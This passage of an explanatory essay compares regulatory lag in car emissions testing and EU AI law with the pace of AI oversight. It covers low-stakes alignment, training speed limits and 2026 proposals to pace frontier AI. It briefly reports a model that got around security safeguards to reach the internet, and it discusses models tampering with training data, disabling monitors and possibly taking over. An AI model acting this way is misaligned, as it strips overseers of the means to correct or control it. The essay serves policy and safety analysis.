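A more realistic laboratory test, the Worldwide Harmonized Light Vehicles Test Procedure, applied to new types of car from September 2017 and to all new cars from September 2018. According to CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017), ICCT researchers expected the test to roughly halve the gap but warned that new loopholes could widen it again. Both the forecast and the warning seem to have been reasonable. In a 2024 follow-up that also used Spritmonitor data, the ICCT put the gap at about 8% for cars from 2018 and 14% for those from 2022.

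Since January 2021, the EU has also required every new car to carry a meter that records its fuel consumption on the road, and the Commission must report every year on the gap between this and the laboratory figure. A carmaker can tune a car for a known driving pattern much more easily than for every journey its owners will make.

Regulators are much slower to act on these measurements. Tietge and colleagues explain that the Commission has until 2027 to assess whether it could adjust each carmaker's official emissions for real-world performance, and any adjustment would begin in 2030. A gap that the meters revealed in 2021 could therefore go uncorrected for nine years. As with the state AI laws, regulators have shortened the time needed to notice a problem much more than the time needed to change the rule.

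### Volkswagen's defeat device

Volkswagen's emissions scandal was deliberate fraud and mainly concerned nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs, rather than CO2. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the company had put software in its diesel cars that recognised official tests. The software turned on the full emissions controls during a test and reduced them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

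Carmakers who used loopholes in the CO2 test were optimising for a poor measure, often within the rules. Volkswagen's cars detected when they were being tested and behaved differently during the test. Updating a laboratory test more often would not necessarily stop this, because engineers can update the software to recognise each new version. Regulators need tests that a car cannot distinguish from ordinary driving. The EU's on-road tests for nitrogen oxides, which became mandatory for most new cars in September 2019, come closer to this.

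### Schrepel's case for adaptive regulation

Thibault Schrepel, a legal scholar in Amsterdam, argues that legislators should stop trying to write "future-proof" rules and instead design laws that people can revise in an orderly way. *Adaptive Regulation* assesses eight EU digital laws from 2022 to 2024 on 14 criteria, such as whether regulators must collect data and who can start a revision. Most of the laws require some monitoring and a review every three to five years. But only the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, requires anything close to continuous data. Under all eight laws, only the European Commission can formally start a revision.

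In a shorter essay, *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, Schrepel (2025) describes these laws as having "sensors without reflexes". The AI Act lists technological breakthroughs and new risks as reasons for revision, but it provides that the Commission "may" propose changes in response, and Schrepel wants "may" replaced with "shall". Schrepel also claims that the Commission can add high-risk uses to the Act's list but cannot remove them. This is wrong because Article 7(3) allows removal under certain conditions.

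Schrepel would keep definitions and fundamental rights in primary law and leave technical details to quicker procedures. Companies would send regulators machine-readable data. A review would be compulsory when an indicator, such as the number of incidents or the cost of compliance, crossed a set threshold. Member states with at least 35% of the EU's population could also demand one. Expert bodies would keep a public record of each change and the reasons for it, so that later officials could learn from it.

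Schrepel's suggested schedule is hardly faster than the present one. It has reviews perhaps every year for technical annexes, every three years for operational rules and every five years for the core of a law, while the AI Act already has yearly and four-yearly reviews. The main difference is that regulators would have to propose a specific change after each review or give reasons for keeping the rule.

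Automatic triggers, like most fast overseers, react to chance. Suppose regulators normally record 20 serious incidents a year, at random times, and a law requires a review when the count is at least 50% above normal. If they count once a year, chance alone triggers a review in about 2% of years. If they count every quarter, chance alone triggers at least one review in about 44% of years. Companies can also influence some indicators. A trigger based on compliance costs, for example, gives them a reason to report high costs.

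### Predictability, due process and lobbying

Frequent revision makes it harder for companies to plan. A regulator that commits to a rule for several years also gains the advantage of moving first, because companies have to adapt to the rule. Schrepel replies that rules can change without undermining legal certainty, as long as people know their obligations. Companies can prepare if a law specifies when reviews happen and what triggers them. *Adaptive Regulation* compares this to traffic lights in Amsterdam that respond to waiting cyclists without confusing anyone.

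The comparison only partly works, because a cyclist needs to know only the light's current colour, while a carmaker designing an engine needs to know the limits that will apply years later. A published review date doesn't provide this information. Long notice periods would, but they also lengthen the lag. Predictability is therefore a good reason to revise rules slowly where products take years to design, but a weaker one where a company can change its product in a week.

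Due process is another reason for caution, because the people a rule affects should be able to comment before it changes, and courts should be able to review the result. Emborg acknowledges that giving the Commission wide powers could weaken democratic legitimacy, but points out that the Parliament and the Council can block delegated acts or withdraw the power to adopt them. Schrepel's triggers are fairly safe on this count because they start a review without changing the rule. This also means they mainly help regulators notice sooner that a rule may need changing. Drafting and adoption stay slow unless legislators delegate more power or shorten consultations, both of which raise concerns about legitimacy.

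Each revision also gives companies another chance to lobby. Margan describes "regulatory entrepreneurs", companies that enter a market where the law is unclear or hostile, grow quickly and then use their customers as a political force to change the law. Uber is the best-known example. Schrepel argues that spreading the power to start reviews prevents capture by any one interest. This might work against a company with influence over the Commission, but it does little against one that can afford to lobby in every review, which small companies and charities often cannot. Schrepel answers that adaptive rules can also be loosened, which helps small companies most, and that legislators can exempt these companies from some duties. These answers address the cost of compliance better than the imbalance in lobbying.

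### Rules that need fewer updates

Legislators could also avoid frequent revision by writing *technology-neutral* rules, which do not refer to particular techniques. Schrepel uses the AI Act as a counterexample. Its first draft deliberately avoided narrow technical categories, but ChatGPT still made its classification unworkable.

This shows that broad wording is not enough, but it is weaker evidence against neutral rules in general. The draft failed because it made a substantive assumption about technology, that every system has an intended purpose. A general duty to prevent foreseeable serious harm would have covered ChatGPT without amendment. However, companies and courts would have to work out what such a duty requires, and Margan notes that principle-based rules depend heavily on trust.

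A more precise kind of neutral rule for cars would limit emissions during real driving. Such a limit would not depend on a particular driving pattern, so regulators would have fewer loopholes to close, though they would still need to check the meters and revise the limit. This approach works best when the harm is easy to measure. CO2 emissions can be calculated almost directly from fuel use, but no meter can yet measure the risk that an AI model poses.

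### The cost of revising a rule before it applies

EU legislators postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules before anyone had to follow them. The European Commission had asked two European standards bodies for technical standards explaining how companies could comply. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and many member states were late in setting up the necessary authorities. The Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025 in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). The final regulation is dated 8 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied.

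The amendment took less than eight months, compared with more than three years for the original Act. Legislators can therefore act quickly when a deadline forces them to, although postponing a rule is easier than redesigning it. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that the EU mainly bought itself time. Schrepel had similarly argued in *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union’s AI Act*, an article for The Regulatory Review, that a pause solves nothing unless legislators also create a way to adjust the law based on experience.

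There was a good case for some delay because, without standards, companies would have had to guess what the rules required, and authorities in different countries might have interpreted them differently. Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that European banks welcomed the extra time. But by October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one of the expected standards, so the new dates could be hard to meet too.

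One postponement makes another seem more plausible. Suppose a company can prepare now for €1 million or wait and prepare in a hurry for €1.3 million. If it thinks there is more than a 23% chance that legislators will make the work unnecessary, waiting is cheaper on average. As more companies reason this way, fewer will be ready, which strengthens the argument for another delay. Delays also put companies that prepared early at a disadvantage to those that waited.

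The Commission originally proposed that the high-risk rules start once standards and other support were available, and no later than the present dates. Schrepel favours adaptive triggers of this kind. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, so companies know when the rules will apply, but the rules cannot start earlier if the standards are ready sooner.

Postponement also gives developers 16 more months to release systems that may never have to comply with the high-risk rules. The rules generally do not cover a system already on the market when they begin to apply, unless its developer significantly changes the design. Selling one unit before the deadline is enough for the developer to keep selling the same model afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. The exemption discourages developers from redesigning an old system, even if a new design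 would be safer.

Legislators have one-sided evidence when they revise a rule before it applies. Companies can already report what it costs them to prepare, but nobody can yet observe the harm the rule would prevent. This makes legislators more likely to loosen the rule than they would be after a few years of experience with it.

They can limit these drawbacks by postponing only the parts that companies cannot yet follow. The EU partly did this. From August 2026, as planned, companies still had to tell customers when they were dealing with a chatbot. The same regulation also banned AI systems that create realistic intimate images of people without their consent. That ban has applied since 2 December 2026, less than five months after the regulation was adopted.

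## Slowing the learner instead of speeding up the overseer

A regulator that cannot revise its rules quickly enough can try to make the technology change more slowly. Developers can likewise try to make a model change more slowly during training. This works best when the overseer can eventually correct every mistake and only needs to limit the harm the learner does until then.

### When constant retraining is enough

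Paul Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* (2021) describes this condition. A setting is *low-stakes* if a model cannot do serious harm in a small number of decisions. Only the model's behaviour over a long period matters, so developers have time to collect new data and retrain it.

Suppose a deployed model meets a new kind of request and handles it badly. The developers score a sample of its decisions, the bad ones get low scores, and the next round of training makes them rarer. By assumption, the bad decisions made before that round do very little harm in total. The developers therefore need an objective that scores decisions correctly, and they need to keep training on it, but they don't have to guarantee in advance that the model will behave well in every new situation. Christiano likes this setting for research because it separates the search for a good objective from the problem of making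 a model pursue that objective robustly.

The argument does not establish what the objective should be. If the scores favour flattery, constant retraining will produce more flattery, and the harm will build up slowly instead of suddenly.

A set of research notes, *low vs high stakes alignment*, makes the lag explicit. Developers can train only on data that is at least $\Delta$ old, where $\Delta$ is perhaps one to three months. A bound $\varepsilon$ limits the harm from any single action, including its later consequences if the model behaves well from then on. If the model takes $n$ actions a day, the most harm it can do within one lag is

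$$H = \varepsilon\, n\, \Delta.$$

For example, a company's customer-service agent might handle 2,000 cases a day and grant refunds of up to €50. If a correction takes 30 days to take effect, the agent can cost the company at most €3 million in that time. If the company can tolerate a loss of only €500,000, it has to cut that maximum to a sixth. It could correct the agent within five days, give it only about 330 cases a day, or cap refunds at about €8. In this formula, slowing the learner reduces the maximum loss as much as speeding up the overseer by the same factor.

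The limit applies to each mistake separately. If the agent makes ten different mistakes one after another, and each costs €500,000 before it is corrected, the company loses €5 million without exceeding the limit in any interval.

### Harm that comes before any correction

Suppose the agent can also delete the company's customer records, which would cost €10 million, or 20 times the tolerated loss. Retraining the agent every hour would not help, because a single action could cause the whole loss. The company has to withdraw the permission, require a person's approval or keep a backup. A backup doesn't change either party's speed, but it lowers $\varepsilon$ by making the deletion reversible.

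Small actions can also add up between corrections. A million copies of a model share the same weights, so a flaw may appear in all of them at once. If each copy does €10 of damage in an hour, the total is €10 million, and even a daily correction would come too late to prevent it.

The calculation also assumes that the overseer keeps working. If a model can tamper with its training data or disable its monitors, the correction may never arrive, and $\Delta$ has no upper limit. This is no longer entirely hypothetical. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that an internal OpenAI model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI then delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026, according to the same report.

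### Ways to slow a model down

The usual technical methods limit different quantities:

| Method | What it limits | What it does not limit |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Distance from a reference policy | How quickly the policy covers that distance |
| Clipped updates | Change per batch of data | Total change over many batches |
| Early stopping | Number of updates | Size of each update |
| Staged rollout | Number of people using a new version | How much the model has changed |

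Clipping is the closest of these to a speed limit. With a common setting, it removes the incentive to raise a token's probability once it is 20% higher than when the policy generated the batch. These increases compound, so 50 batches could multiply a probability by about 9,100, enough to take a token from 0.01% to 91%. Updates aimed at other tokens can also push the probability past the 20% limit within a single batch.

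A KL penalty subtracts from the reward in proportion to the policy's divergence from the reference policy, so a large enough increase in reward can still outweigh the penalty for a large move. With a penalty weight of 0.1, increasing the divergence by 1 improves the objective whenever it raises the reward by more than 0.1.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty did not improve the trade-off between true reward and distance from the initial policy. At a given KL divergence, penalised policies reached higher proxy scores than unpenalised ones, but their gold scores were no better. The penalty acted much like early stopping, halting the policy sooner on the same overoptimisation curve. Gao and colleagues caution that the result could be sensitive to their training settings, but it is a good reason not to expect a slower policy to learn something better from the same flawed reward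 model. To benefit from slowing the policy, developers have to use the extra time to refresh the reward model or end the run.

Staged rollout leaves the policy unchanged and reduces $n$. If the refund company gives a new version of its agent to 1% of customers, the worst loss over 30 days falls from €3 million to €30,000. But the agent handles only 600 cases, so a fault that affects one case in 1,000 has a 45% chance of appearing. With 10% of customers, the chance is 99.8% and the worst loss is €300,000, still within the limit. The smallest first stage is therefore not the safest choice if the company plans to release the agent to everyone afterwards.

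### The proposals to pace AI development

In 2026, AI companies and their employees proposed slowing AI development as a whole. Here the learner is the succession of frontier models, and the overseer is the group of researchers, outside evaluators and governments who test them and decide what developers may do next. The main worry is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models help build better ones and so speed up the learner. The evaluation organisation METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026).

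In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. They want the option of slowing down to allow time for stronger oversight, and note that competition discourages any company or country from doing so alone. Anthropic's chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) for slowing down so that work on risk prevention can keep up.

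The follow-up, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines legislation and describes steps that Anthropic has taken voluntarily. Three intervals matter here:

- Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security.
- For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research on improving future models' capabilities.
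- Amodei wants a law that sets this waiting period at perhaps 60 to 90 days for all frontier developers, and lets an agency lengthen it.

A simple model shows how a waiting period could work. Let $x$ be the capability of the newest models, and suppose that progress depends entirely on help from models that are at least $w$ days old:

$$\dot x(t) = g\,x(t-w).$$

This is the equation for delayed correction with the sign reversed. Delay can destabilise a correction, but here it slows self-reinforcing growth. If capability would double every 30 days without a wait, a 60-day wait stretches the doubling time to 60 days, and a 14-day wait to about 39. If capability would double every 360 days, the 60-day wait stretches this to about 400. A fixed wait therefore works as a speed limit should, slowing very fast progress much more than slow progress.

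The model exaggerates the effect in one respect, since people also do research and would carry on during the wait.

### How much time the delays would buy

Forecasters have estimated the effects with more detailed models. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates for two milestones from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's latest model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, so the two sets of figures are not independent.

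| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. For the longer wait, he generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement in a model.

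The six-week pretraining delay has a much smaller estimated effect, postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, according to Lifland, although the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the delay. Anthropic delayed one training run but continued its other research, so better methods can make up most of the lost time. A waiting period, by contrast, applies to every new model, so it can delay a distant milestone by more than the length of a single wait.

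Even so, Gould and Bostock point out that 126 days is far less than the extra year or two Amodei had hoped pacing would provide. During a wait, researchers keep using the best model that has already cleared its own waiting period, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

### Limits based on capability

OpenAI proposed limits that depend on capability instead of time. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by the company's chief scientist, suggests *perplexity* as a shared measure, which describes how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Its logarithm, also called the pretraining loss, is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower values mean better predictions, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a log-perplexity of 0.69.

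Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. Under the proposal, developers would agree not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, however long that took. One example of a milestone is a successor to *chain-of-thought monitoring*, the practice of checking the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

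Recent progress shows why a calendar schedule would be hard to set. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Crossing a range as wide as Pachocki's would take about eleven months at the old rate and about seven weeks at the new one. At the new rate, an overseer that reviewed its safeguards every six months could miss the whole range.

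Anthropic's chief science officer replied with the company's loss curve and an offer to collaborate on shared measures. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objects that loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. A Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives Kaplan's examples. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149.

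Kaplan also warns that developers could change their loss by adjusting the training set-up or the format of the test. Carmakers did much the same with the laboratory test for CO2. Kaplan adds that a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Kaplan would combine several measures, including a model's ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

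Perplexity is also hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers their perplexity per token. If a word contributes 1.2 to the total loss, the average loss per token is 1.2 when the word is one token and 0.6 when it is two, although the prediction is equally good. Developers could fix this by measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts, but that measure would still omit reinforcement learning.

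*People must remain in control of the future*, an OpenAI essay by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, adopts the idea of successive limits with proof of adequate safeguards at each one. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, observes that the essay does not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or propose a penalty. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, concludes that the proposal amounts to no limits at all. That seems a fair description of the current text, though a developer that accepted the principle would find it harder to refuse a specific limit later.

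### Regulatory capture

Some critics suspect that the companies want rules that suit them. Amodei acknowledges in the September essay that Anthropic's calls for regulation have led critics to accuse it of "regulatory capture," in which an industry controls the regulation meant to restrain it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with that essay that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but questioned whether the AI industry should police itself, especially when Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

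The charge would fit some parts of the November plan better than others. Large companies can more easily afford mandatory assessments and audits, so these could protect Anthropic from smaller rivals. But the waiting period applies only to models with significantly greater capabilities, which gives companies behind the frontier time to catch up. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and opposes any weakening of liability for harm (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*), positions that a company wanting only light regulation would have little reason to take.

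These points don't answer Karpf's objection, which is about who decides. Anthropic's voluntary wait is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei recommends requiring by law. The Straits Times links the difference to pressure from competitors and investors, which would affect any company that sets its own speed limit.

### The case for a full pause

Other critics think the plan is far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. Häggström supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would then add only 84 days of delay, even if all research stopped during each one.

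Christiano has also called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. If that is right, developers can no longer rely on the low-stakes assumption, since later retraining would not undo a takeover.

Amodei answers that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. In this view, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and companies can make the risks very small through careful choices. Lifland, by contrast, expects that making the risks very small would require many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. Under this proposal, if the negotiations failed and China was determined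 to race, the US would resume research as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about how long the overseer needs. Suppose dangerous capabilities are 300 days away and the necessary safety work will take 400. A 60-day waiting period that adds 126 days would then be just enough. If the safety work will take ten years, the same wait would make almost no difference, and only a long pause would help. Nobody knows the real figure, which is an argument for a policy that can be extended.

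### A wait in which the overseer learns nothing

If nobody does safety work during a delay, that work still takes 400 days afterward. The danger arrives later, which has some value, but the learner is just as far ahead of its overseer as before. The delay may even leave the overseer worse off if a less careful competitor takes the lead in the meantime.

Anthropic used its pretraining delay to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, The Straits Times reports. The delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only a few days, so most of its benefit probably comes from this extra work. In effect, Anthropic sped up the overseer more than it slowed the learner. It could have moved the same staff without delaying the training run, although the delay presumably made it easier to spare them.

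The 14-day wait restricts only capabilities research, so Anthropic can use the new model for safety research first. For two weeks, this could give the overseer a better tool than the learner has, provided that the safety researchers can trust the model's help. Outside evaluators who already work inside the company can also start testing on the first day, but an auditor who visits once a year on a random date has only about a 4% chance of arriving during any particular 14-day wait.

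To tell whether a wait has narrowed the gap, people need to measure both the learner and the overseer. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. If AI performs more of the research during a wait but oversight does not improve, the overseer is probably still falling behind.

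A fixed waiting period ends on schedule even if the overseer has learned nothing. Pachocki's limits would last until the overseer reached its milestone, and Anthropic will similarly extend its pretraining delay if progress is unsatisfactory. Both approaches require someone to judge whether progress is good enough, and Anthropic makes that judgment for its own delay.
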